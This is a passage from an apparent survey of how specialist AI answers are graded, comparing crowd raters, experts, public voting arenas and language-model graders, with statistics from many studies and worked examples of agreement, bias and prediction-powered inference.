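A more basic objection is that some answers have no true label to infer. In the bariatric question, a physician could reasonably accept both routine and conditional thiamine testing. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a grader may consider more than one rating correct.

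Most grading forms hide this, because they force the grader to choose one option. The alternative is to ask for every option the grader considers reasonable, which Guerdan and colleagues call a response set. Suppose that two panels of ten physicians each judge an answer, and that in both panels three pass it and seven fail it:

| What the physician considers reasonable | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
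| Only a pass | 3 | 3 |
| Only a fail | 7 | 2 |
| Either, but chooses "fail" when forced | 0 | 5 |

Seven physicians in the first panel think that passing the answer would be a mistake, but only two in the second do. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot distinguish such panels, even if no grader makes an error. Adding a third option for "both are reasonable" would distinguish them. In their simulations of choosing between model graders, one human rating per item with that option was as useful as three without it.

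Their framework separates careless errors from differences in how people interpret a task, so it does not treat every dissenting grade as a valid point of view. But errors and differences in interpretation look the same in a list of grades.

If several grades can be right, a majority vote discards information. A 6–4 split and a 10–0 vote both become "pass", so a reward model's training data doesn't show which verdicts were close. Borgohain and Mariathas argue for keeping the whole distribution of grades, so that a benchmark can distinguish a model that is wrong from one whose answer agrees with a minority of physicians. Cortes and Lawrence similarly suggest that if some committee decisions are bound to be wrong, it may be better for the errors to vary than for every committee to reject the same kind of paper.

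Keeping the distribution of verdicts is sensible, but some minority verdicts are mistakes rather than reasonable views, as when a committee accepts a paper because it missed a broken proof. Asking graders for a sentence of explanation would help to tell the two apart, and it costs much less than another grader.

Estimating how expert opinion is distributed also takes more than two graders. In HealthBench, 94.1 percent of cases have exactly two. If one passes an answer and the other fails it, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of physicians who would pass it runs from about 1 to 99 percent. Adding graders to every case would be very expensive, so it makes sense to add them where disagreement is likely. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), models from three companies labelled 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate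 their majority label was. Experts can therefore use disagreement between models to find difficult items and criteria that need rewriting, although this will miss items on which all the models make the same mistake.

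## When can crowd raters judge specialist answers?

Crowd raters are much easier to recruit than specialists, and they can usually judge an answer's clarity, tone and relevance. On the bariatric question, they would notice an answer that discussed diet instead of blood tests, but few could say whether zinc belongs in the yearly panel.

Omissions are especially hard for crowd raters to spot. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) points out that an answer that describes a drug's benefits but leaves out a dangerous interaction gives the patient no sign that anything is missing.

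### Comfort and agreement

Untrained people might do better at judging emotional support, since everybody has some experience of it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, tested this with 30 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 replied to each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Raters checked whether each reply soothed (comforted the writer), reframed (offered another way to see the situation) or endorsed (agreed with the writer about what happened and who was to blame).

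Ninety-four American adults rated the 90 replies, with about three raters per reply. Two experts from a university counselling programme independently rated 60 of the replies.

| Agreement between | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Average lay rating and average expert rating | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The first row is an intraclass correlation and the others are weighted kappas, but the two statistics can be read in much the same way. Endorsement was the hardest behaviour for everyone to judge. A majority of lay raters spotted only 18 of the 30 instances (60 percent) that both experts had marked, compared with 86 percent for soothing.

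Lay raters also found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4), even though the friend endorsed more and reframed less. Chi and colleagues see this as a blind spot in grading by user preference. The missed instances are better evidence of a blind spot than the helpfulness scores. The friend agreed with the writer's interpretation only 13 percentage points more often than the therapist, so even raters who disliked such agreement might have scored the two similarly. Agreeing is also reasonable sometimes, because the writer really has been treated badly.

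The table also gives a clue about why lay raters struggle with endorsement. Suppose that they and the experts are judging the same thing and differ only through independent errors. By the formula for averaging graders in the previous section, three lay raters with a reliability of 0.08 have a combined reliability of 0.21, and two experts at 0.40 have 0.57. Their averages should then agree at roughly

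$$\sqrt{0.21 \times 0.57} \approx 0.34$$

The actual figure was 0.41, so noise alone could explain the disagreement. For soothing, the same calculation gives 0.68, but the actual figure was only 0.53, which suggests that lay raters and experts differ systematically about what counts as comfort. These estimates are rough because the 95 percent interval for the experts' agreement on endorsement runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

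If noise is the problem with endorsement, more raters would help. Thirty lay raters would have a combined reliability of about 0.72, higher than that of the two experts.

### What averaging removes

That estimate assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Suppose an answer's true quality on a ten-point scale is *q*, and rater *j* gives it a score of

$$x_j = q + c + e_j$$

Here *c* is an error that all the raters share, such as extra credit for a confident tone. The term *e*ⱼ is the rater's own error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of *σ*. The average of *n* scores is

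$$\bar{x} = q + c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j$$

The last term has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*, so it shrinks as raters join, but *c* stays the same. With *c* = 1 and *σ* = 2:

| Raters | Typical individual error left in the average | Shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

If raters score an answer one point too high on average, ten thousand of them would produce a very precise score that is still one point too high. In a vote between two answers, adding raters can make the wrong result more likely. If polish leads 55 percent of people to prefer the weaker answer, that answer wins about 84 percent of the time with 101 voters and 99.9 percent of the time with 1,001.

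An error that raters share affects a comparison between answers only if it favours one of them. Extra credit for polish does this by raising the more polished answer's score, whereas a grader's overall harshness lowers both scores equally and cancels out.

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found signs that crowdworkers make both shared and individual errors. Three experts and a group of crowdworkers rated 200 supportive text conversations on 21 questions in all. Agreement between two experts, measured by weighted kappa, was typically 0.58, but between the experts and the crowd it was 0.33. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter remarked that everyone wishes things were different. The experts considered this dismissive. One of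 four crowdworkers agreed, while the others saw it as validating emotions, encouraging the person to say more, or showing understanding.

Neither averaging the crowdworkers' ratings nor giving them an hour of training raised their agreement to the experts' level. But the test of averaging was weak, because typically only three crowdworkers rated each conversation used in it.

### Cues that stand in for correctness

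Raters who cannot check an answer have to rely on features they can see, such as its tone. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers in more and less assertive styles, and found that crowd raters noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive ones. The same year, Xu, Song and colleagues asked experts in seven fields to choose between long answers and explain why. The experts often cited completeness, which is hard to judge without knowing what a complete answer would contain.

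*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) measured such cues in a much larger sample, about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19 percent higher odds of winning, after accounting for other formatting and for which models wrote the answers. That would raise a 50 percent chance of winning to 54 percent. The increase in odds fell to 11 percent after also accounting for length and language. Answers with a more varied vocabulary had about 17 percent higher odds of winning.

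Bold text seemed to matter more for questions on law (44 percent) and health (36 percent) than on education (15 percent), although the estimates for individual subjects are uncertain. The pattern is worrying if voters rely on formatting most where they know least, but legal and medical answers may also benefit more from clear signposting.

Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. It also lowered the ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of ability that combines many benchmarks, from 0.72 to 0.64 across 38 models. Strong models may organise their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes some real quality along with the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. An experiment that changed the formatting and kept the content fixed would do more to settle the question.

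Raters also differ in what they see as competence. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared a chatbot that prescribed medication with one that refused to. Participants with more education tended to prefer the one that refused, and those with less education preferred the one that prescribed. Several said that a consultation without a prescription had no value.

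### Patients, doctors and therapists

Patients and professionals sometimes disagree about which answers are more accurate. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, patients rated ChatGPT's answers about inflammatory bowel disease as slightly more accurate than doctors' answers, while physicians rated the doctors' answers as more accurate. Both groups found ChatGPT's answers more complete. Perhaps the patients took completeness as a sign of accuracy.

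But patients do not always favour the chatbot. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel rated replies to people with cancer. For messages about medical decisions, the panel rated the chatbot's replies as slightly trustworthy or worse 49 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the physicians' replies. For requests for general information, the figure was about 22 percent for both.

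Experts may not always see through polish. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists rated answers to 90 questions from a public forum. Each question had one answer from a licensed therapist and another from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, and the raters weren't told that a model had written any of them. Both groups rated the models' answers higher for clarity, support and respect, and overall. The therapists also found them more professionally acceptable.

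Here the crowd would have been a good substitute for the professionals, but it is less clear that either group was judging the quality of the advice. The models' answers were longer and more positive in tone, and both groups rated them as clearer even though the therapists' answers scored better on a standard readability formula. But therapists posting on a public forum may not have tried very hard, so the models' answers may actually have been better. About three quarters of the users still said they would rather get help from a human therapist.

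Crowd ratings that don't track accuracy may still be useful for judging whether patients can understand an answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople rated medical answers from three models favourably, with little difference between the models. Among ChatGPT's answers, those that five physicians considered more accurate and complete were harder for the laypeople to understand. Patients can reasonably object to a correct answer they can't follow, and physicians may not be the best people to notice the problem.

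### Public votes and researchers' votes

The largest crowd experiments are public voting sites. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, a tie or "both are bad". As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64 percent of the time.

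LMArena also publishes an expert ranking, but it does not check voters' qualifications. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model classifies each question by whether it seems to reflect expert thinking, and about 5.5 percent pass. Arena's help page describes these questions as the work of "expert contributors", but the filter does not establish who wrote them. An economist or a student preparing for an exam might have written one published example, which asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in proving that Nash equilibria exist.

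The expert questions change the ranking. On them, the top 30 models spread over 84 points, compared with 56 in random samples of the same number of votes. In December 2025, Arena's *Studying the Frontier* put Claude Opus 4.5 at 1460 on general questions and 1545 on expert ones, and Grok 4.1 at 1465 and 1440. Arena attributes such gaps to experts' higher standards, but harder questions may also expose differences between models no matter who votes. Showing the same answers to verified experts and to other voters would separate these explanations.

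In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead sorted voters on a rival site by profession and found that profession affects which models people prefer. Scale Labs, which runs the site, reports that software engineers and non-experts favour different model families on coding tasks. This is more direct evidence that expertise matters, though engineers probably also ask different coding questions.

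*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) selected its voters more carefully, recruiting 102 researchers with at least two peer-reviewed publications each and giving them an hour of training. They asked questions about the scientific literature and voted on pairs of answers. The two models in each pair worked from the same retrieved papers, and the site removed bold text and bullet points from their answers. A second researcher from a similar background agreed with the first 82 percent of the time. The kappa was 0.76, about twice that of HealthBench's physicians.

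The two sites order some leading models quite differently:

| Model | LMArena expert score, late 2025 | SciArena score, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1484 | 1126 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1465 | 1061 |
| GPT-5 | 1461 | 1123 |
| o3 | 1444 | 1151 |

Only the order within each column is meaningful. OpenAI's o3 comes last of the four on LMArena's expert questions and first on SciArena. Some of this difference must come from the questions, the supplied papers and the plain formatting, so the comparison does not show how much the choice of voters matters.

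On Search Arena, a public site for answers that draw on web searches, irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in the model that predicts votes). On SciArena, where researchers vote, supporting citations helped (0.155) and irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt (−0.154). The researchers apparently checked whether citations were relevant and supported the answer, or at least knew enough to be suspicious. Length also mattered less to them (0.141, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena).

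SciArena later opened to the public. When three of its authors reviewed 150 of the new votes, they could not judge 17 because the subject was unfamiliar, and they thought 12 of the other 133 were wrong. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the public votes are reliable. That 9 percent error rate is low, but the reviewers often worked outside their specialties, so they may have missed some errors.

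### What the crowd does better

Crowds can detect much smaller differences between models than a panel of specialists can. A model that leads another by ten rating points wins only about 51.4 percent of votes, and detecting that lead with 80 percent probability takes roughly 9,500 votes between the two. Researchers cast 20,832 votes on SciArena, spread over 47 models. This precision is useful only if the votes measure the right thing. If they don't, developers can exploit the mismatch. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's complaint that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 customised to win human preference.

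Users can also say when neither answer meets their needs. In the talk *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (AI Engineer, 2026), Peter Gostev of Arena reported that voters marked both answers as bad in about 9 percent of contests between the top 25 models, down from 17–20 percent before reasoning models appeared. Dissatisfaction fell less in medicine, finance and law. Harder questions could explain some of the difference, and voters would not flag two fluent answers that share a mistake.

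Experts are not always more consistent than non-experts. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), both groups rated AI analyses of lung cancer data. A single quality rating had a reliability of −0.15 among experts and 0.11 among non-experts. The sample was too small to rank the two groups, but neither group's ratings were dependable.

Users are the authority on some questions. For one set of conversations, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had asked for support. The crowd agreed with these support-seekers more than the experts did on six of nine qualities, such as whether a reply made them feel understood, with a typical kappa of 0.33 for the crowd and 0.11 for the experts. This may only mean that crowdworkers and support-seekers both rate generously. But when experts and users disagree about whether a reply made the user feel understood, there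 seems little reason to side with the experts.

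## Can a model grade in place of an expert?

A language model is trained on more medical, legal and mathematical text than any crowd rater has read, and it can grade thousands of answers overnight. Some model graders now agree with experts about as often as experts agree with one another. Others give very different grades from experts, and even close agreement doesn't prove that the model is right.

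### From prompt to verdict

A model grader needs a prompt that sets its task. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) told models to act as strict academic evaluators of graduate-level mathematics. The prompt also contains the answer to be graded and usually something to grade it against, such as a reference answer or a list of criteria. The model returns its verdict in a fixed form so that a program can record it. In *QEDBENCH*, the verdict is one of six scores from 0 to 1. To check the verdicts, experts grade a sample of the same answers and the developer compares the two sets of grades.

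How closely a model's grades match an expert's depends partly on what the model receives along with the answer. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. When models saw only the problem and the solution, their agreement with the experts (weighted kappa) never exceeded 0.53. Adding a correct solution and a marking scheme raised agreement by 0.06 on average, although a few smaller models did worse. Even then, no model reached 0.70, while the two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76.

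Having a model grade the same answer repeatedly helped only slightly. When the model had the marking scheme, the most common of its 16 grades agreed with the experts about 5 percent better than a single grade did.

### An early test in dietetics and mental health

Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group compared pairs of AI answers to 25 questions in its own field, and OpenAI's GPT-4, now long outdated, compared the same pairs. The dietitians agreed with one another 75 percent of the time and the psychologists 72 percent. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64 percent of the time and the psychologists 60 percent. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert in the field raised both of its agreement rates by four percentage points.

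These percentages appear to be counts out of 25 questions, which would make four points a single question. Someone tossing a coin would match the dietitians on at least 16 of the 25 about one time in nine. The results therefore give little reason to trust GPT-4 in these fields, but the sample is too small to show how far it fell short.

The experts' and GPT-4's explanations are more informative. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told readers what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts wanted short answers that a patient could follow.

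Szymanski and colleagues then gave the same pairs to people without training, who agreed with GPT-4 on 80 percent of them in both fields. They suspect that GPT-4 had learned the preferences of ordinary raters because developers had trained it mostly on their ratings. That is plausible, but the model and the untrained raters may also have agreed because both missed the errors that bothered the experts.

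### Law and finance

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, found much closer agreement. Their benchmark has 1,100 questions in law and finance, each with 10 to 30 criteria written by a professional. For 101 of the questions, two experts and three models judged whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion:

| Grader | Average kappa with the experts | Average macro-F1 |
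|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| One expert against the other | 0.589 | 0.813 |

GPT-4.1 and o4-mini score slightly higher than the experts on kappa and slightly lower on macro-F1, so it is fairest to call the result a tie. Akyürek and colleagues chose o4-mini as their grader because it was cheaper.

The models had an easier task than GPT-4 did in the earlier study. An expert had already decided what a good answer should contain, so the models only had to check whether it was there. For example, one criterion deducts points if an answer discusses an irrelevant section of the US tax code. A careful reader can apply that criterion without the tax expertise needed to write it. The result supports using a model to apply an expert's standard, but not to replace the expert.

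Even with criteria, results vary. In medicine, the model grader that Zhao and colleagues tested was within the physicians' range, but the one Yan and colleagues tested fell well short of it.

### Are model graders too lenient?

Model graders have a reputation for generosity, and a study of payment risk supports it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, had five models explain what makes some kinds of merchant riskier than others for a payment network. The models then scored all five explanations on a ten-point scale, and so did 26 industry experts, who did not know which model had written which. The models' scores were 0.46 points higher on average, a sizable difference given that the experts' averages for the best and worst explanations were only 1.15 points apart.

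GPT-5.1 scored its own explanation almost exactly as the experts did, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each scored their own more than a point higher than the experts did, which may be partly due to self-preference.

In university mathematics, some model graders passed more proofs than experts did. For *QEDBENCH*, 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours grading five models' proofs of 272 problems, and seven models graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2 percent, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1 percent and DeepSeek-V3 72.2 percent.

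DeepSeek-V3 seems to match the experts best, but it passed 39.6 percent of the proofs they failed and failed 12.3 percent of the proofs they passed. As shares of all the proofs, these are

$$\text{passed against the experts: } 0.323 \times 0.396 \approx 0.128$$

$$\text{failed against the experts: } 0.677 \times 0.123 \approx 0.083$$

DeepSeek-V3 disagreed with the experts on roughly 21 of every 100 proofs. Most of these disagreements cancel out, leaving the pass rate less than five points too high. A developer who checked only the pass rate would therefore think the grader was nearly perfect.

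Gonzalez and colleagues consider GPT-5.2 Pro the strongest of the seven, but it passed 38 percent of the proofs that experts had marked as failing. It may have had an advantage because it drafted the rubrics that the experts then revised.

The direction of the bias depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, Grok 4's scores were too low by 0.15 and DeepSeek-V3's by 0.14. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts in complex analysis accept routine steps without comment, while the models took off marks when a proof did not spell them out.

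Leniency also depended on the grading procedure. On the Olympiad solutions, Ospanov and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B gave 1.81 points too many out of 7. When they had it write an argument for each possible grade and then judge which was fairest, its grades were 0.98 points too low. The same change reduced Kimi K2.5's excess from 2.15 points to 0.20. A model's leniency therefore can't be measured once and subtracted from its grades under every procedure.

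In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026), seven models graded up to 56 student projects that teaching assistants had already marked. All seven were harsher than the teaching assistants, with an average gap ranging from 6.3 points out of 100 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 48.1 for GPT-6 Sol.

Claude Opus 5.5 marked the projects 41 points lower than the teaching assistants did, but its marks had the highest correlation with theirs, at 0.74. Haiku 4.5 had the smallest gap in marks and the lowest correlation, at 0.46. Opus 5.5 would be more useful for finding the best projects.

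A model that grades harshly can still miss errors. Alexander also planted errors, one at a time, in an AI-written project that the seven models had scored at 95 percent on average. A wrong number in the headline finding lowered the average only to 92, and Opus 5.5 gave 82 with or without it. The only error with a large effect was made-up data described as a real download. Six of the models gave that version zero, as the rubric required, but Haiku 4.5 still gave it full marks. The wrong headline number had little effect partly because a false headline can affect only a few of the rubric's 26 items.

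Expressed as percentages of each scale, the differences between models and people are:

| Material | Models' average score minus people's |
|---|---|
| Explanations of merchant risk | +5 |
| University proofs in combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick | +36 |
| University proofs in complex analysis, Grok 4 | −15 |
| Olympiad solutions, four models with a marking scheme | −9 to +31 |
| Student data science projects, seven models | −48 to −6 |

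Models are often lenient graders, but not always. The student projects may be the exception because some of the students had never written code before the course, and teaching assistants may reasonably mark beginners with their progress in mind. Alternatively, models may give too much credit for polish, which AI answers and edited Olympiad solutions have and student work often lacks. Teaching assistants could help separate these explanations by grading some of the AI-written projects without knowing where they came from.

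### Sixteen proofs from First Proof

Research proofs that experts have refereed make a good test of a model grader because the referees' reports record the errors as well as the verdict. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) used the June reports from First Proof to build a benchmark called FirstProofGradingBench. From the 39 solutions, they removed those of one AI system, on the organisers' advice, because each contained so many errors. They then kept a solution only if its referees all called it essentially flawless or all wanted major revisions or worse. That left 16 solutions, 3 of them correct and 13 flawed, with 24 separate errors among the flawed ones.

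A grader that rejected everything would get 13 of the 16 verdicts right, so Barkallah and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to name the errors. They measured recall, the share of the referees' errors that the model found, and precision, the share of the model's objections that matched one of the referees' errors:

| Method, with a single run | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole proof at once | 0.54 | 0.76 |
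| Divide the proof into parts and check each one | 0.66 | 0.77 |

In the second method, the model rewrites the proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion. It then checks each module, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. Further runs raised recall to 0.71, so even this method missed more than a quarter of the errors. In a single run, the methods differ by about three errors, which is too few to be sure the difference is real. Precision may be higher than measured, because if the model finds a real flaw that the referees overlooked, it counts as a false alarm.

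Barkallah and colleagues had good reason to leave out disputed solutions, since these have no agreed verdict against which to test a model. But experts tend to disagree about borderline cases, which are also the hardest for a model. Suppose that a model gives the right verdict on 95 percent of 60 clear proofs and on 60 percent of 40 borderline ones. Its accuracy is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 60 + 0.60 \times 40}{100} = 0.81$$

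Now suppose that the referees disagree on 3 of the clear proofs and 20 of the borderline ones, and that somebody removes these 23. If the model does equally well on the proofs of each kind that remain, its accuracy becomes

$$\frac{0.95 \times 57 + 0.60 \times 20}{77} \approx 0.86$$

The score has gone up by five points and the model is no better.

FirstProofGradingBench also excludes solutions for which all the referees wanted only minor revisions, so it contains nothing just above First Proof's pass mark. The referees agree about every solution that remains, so nobody can use the benchmark to measure how well one referee would predict another's verdict and compare that with a model's performance.

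Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. This test set doesn't depend on referees agreeing, but it includes only errors that authors found and announced. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, missed roughly 40 percent of the known errors after eight runs with either method.

### Is a model that matches the experts as good as one?

In *PRBench*, two models agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but that doesn't necessarily mean the models are as good as another expert.

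Suppose that two experts each give the right pass-or-fail verdict 80 percent of the time and that their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

of the answers. A model that is right 90 percent of the time and also errs independently agrees with each expert on

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

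So a model that is right 80 percent of the time agrees with the experts 68 percent of the time, exactly as often as they agree with each other, and a model that is better than the experts agrees with them more often. Under these assumptions the conclusion is sound. But even a model that was never wrong would agree with each expert only 80 percent of the time, because the experts are wrong on the rest, so an agreement rate that looks mediocre may be the best that any grader could achieve.

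The argument fails if the mistakes are not independent. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *e* the expert's, and *w* the share of answers that both get wrong. Their agreement is then

$$a = m + e - 1 + 2w$$

With *e* at 0.8, models of very different quality can have the same agreement rate:

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong together with a given expert | Agreement with that expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs independently | 90% | 2% | 74% |
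| Shares many of the experts' mistakes | 70% | 12% | 74% |
| Never errs | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The 70 percent model is wrong more often than either expert, yet it agrees with each of them more often than they agree with each other. It might have learned the field's common misconceptions from the same textbooks the experts used.

Experts can also share mistakes, as two graders might if they trained at the same hospital. Suppose each grades 20 percent of answers wrongly. If they are wrong together on 15 percent of answers, instead of the 4 percent expected if their errors were independent, they agree with each other 90 percent of the time. A model that never errs agrees with each of them only 80 percent of the time, so it looks worse than a typical expert when measured by agreement.

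Wang and colleagues compared the risk levels in each model's explanation with four years of payment data, which came from neither the experts nor the models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which the experts had ranked first, also matched the data best, with a rank correlation of 0.77. GPT-5.1, which they had ranked second, came fourth with 0.56. This difference need not be a mistake by the experts, who were also scoring clarity and usefulness, but it shows that they did not rank the models by accuracy alone.

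### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) offers some evidence on this question, although its models appraised research papers rather than AI answers. Three experts and four models answered questions about each of 24 papers on whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. The researchers then added each model to the experts in turn and checked whether average agreement fell.

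Adding GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano made no significant difference to overall agreement, but adding Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it. The Gemini models were more lenient in judging whether a paper met the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. The four models still agreed with one another significantly more than the experts did.

Accurate graders tend to agree, so the models' agreement with one another does not by itself prove that they share mistakes. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on 82 percent of yes-or-no verdicts, compared with 68 percent for the two experts in the example. But each model would also agree with each expert on 74 percent, more than the experts agree with each other. In the study's written answers, the models overlapped much more with one another than the experts did, but they overlapped with the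 experts no more than the experts did with one another. The arithmetic is only a rough guide to written answers, but it suggests that greater accuracy alone does not explain the models' agreement.

The overlap between the models may partly reflect similar phrasing, especially since GPT-5 scored it. But some of it was substantive, because the models tended to leave out the same points on questions about methods, such as whether the sample was large enough. They were also less likely than the experts to mention possible errors or missing information in a paper. A second model would often have missed the same things as the first.

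Gonzalez and colleagues give an example from algebra, a proof meant to show that a certain map leaves every rational number unchanged. The proof was circular because it assumed this result, and the expert gave it half marks. All seven model graders missed the circular reasoning, so a majority vote among them could not have caught it. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 were among those that gave full marks.

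It is hard to know how typical this is. If seven graders each missed 40 percent of flawed proofs independently, all seven would miss about one flawed proof in 600. The experts gave failing grades to roughly 440 of the proofs in *QEDBENCH*, so a single unanimous miss could be bad luck. Counting all the unanimous misses would show whether there are more than chance predicts, and would be a better guide to the value of a panel of models than their average accuracy.

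### Making a small expert sample go further

Few developers can afford to have experts grade every answer, but many can pay for a few hundred expert grades and use them to decide whether to let a model grade the rest. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a procedure for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, which requires at least three experts to have graded the same sample.

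The test sets aside one expert, say Expert A, and asks on each answer whether A or the model matches more of the remaining experts. A tie counts for both. Let *ρ*ₘ be the share of answers on which the model does at least as well as A, and *ρ*ₐ the share on which A does at least as well as the model. The model wins against A if a statistical test supports

$$\rho_m > \rho_a - \varepsilon$$

The allowance *ε* is included because a model is cheaper and faster than human graders. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the human graders are experts. The procedure then repeats the test, setting aside each of the other experts in turn and correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

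Suppose that, out of 100 answers, the model matches more of the remaining experts than A does on 10, fewer on 15, and the same number on 75. Then *ρ*ₘ is 0.85 and *ρ*ₐ is 0.90, so the model is five points behind, with a standard error of about five points. The model wins because this gap is well within an allowance of 20 points, but it would not win if there were no allowance.

The alternative annotator test puts the burden of proof on the model, because a small sample leaves too much uncertainty for the model to pass. In the study of cancer papers, a model counted as an expert's equal if the researchers found no significant difference, which is more likely with fewer papers. But the alternative annotator test has weaknesses too. Its allowance is generous if the missing 20 points are dangerous answers. It also judges the model by how well it matches the remaining experts, so a model that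 shares their mistakes will do very well.

A developer who only wants an average, such as the share of answers that experts would pass, can use both kinds of grader at once. In *Prediction-powered inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) have a model grade everything and use the expert sample to correct its bias. Let *f* be the model's grade and *Y* the expert's. With *N* answers that only the model has graded and *n* that both have graded, the estimate is

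$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_j - f(X_j)\bigr)$$

The first term is the model's average grade on the large set of answers *X̃*. The second is the average difference between the experts' grades and the model's on the small set *X*.

Suppose a model passes 80 percent of 10,000 answers. On 200 others, chosen at random from the same source, it passes 158 and an expert passes 136. The correction is −22/200, or −11 points, so the estimate of the expert's pass rate is 69 percent. On average, this correction removes the model's bias, however lenient the model is.

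The gain in precision depends on how closely the model follows the expert on individual answers. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - f)}{n}$$

If the model passed 30 of the 200 answers that the expert failed, and failed 8 that the expert passed, the combined estimate has a standard error of 3.0 points, compared with 3.3 for the expert's 200 grades alone. Adding the 10,000 model grades therefore improves precision about as much as 40 more expert grades would. If the two had disagreed on only 10 answers, 8 in one direction and 2 in the other, the combined estimate would have been as precise as one from more than 800 expert grades. A refinement of the method gives the model's grades less weight when they track the expert's poorly, which would raise the gain in the first case from about 40 expert grades to about 80.

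The method estimates the average grade experts would give, including any mistakes they share, but does not identify which individual grades are wrong. The sample that experts grade must also represent the answers whose scores it is used to correct. In *QEDBENCH*, Llama 4 Maverick's scores in combinatorics need to come down by 0.36. A developer who applied that correction to complex analysis could easily replace one bias with another.

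## Should experts score by rubric or by overall judgement?

Corrections like these treat the expert's grade as the standard, but that grade depends partly on the grading method. With a rubric, the expert checks separate criteria. With overall judgement, often called holistic scoring, the expert weighs everything at once and either gives one score or picks the better of two answers. The two methods can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders.

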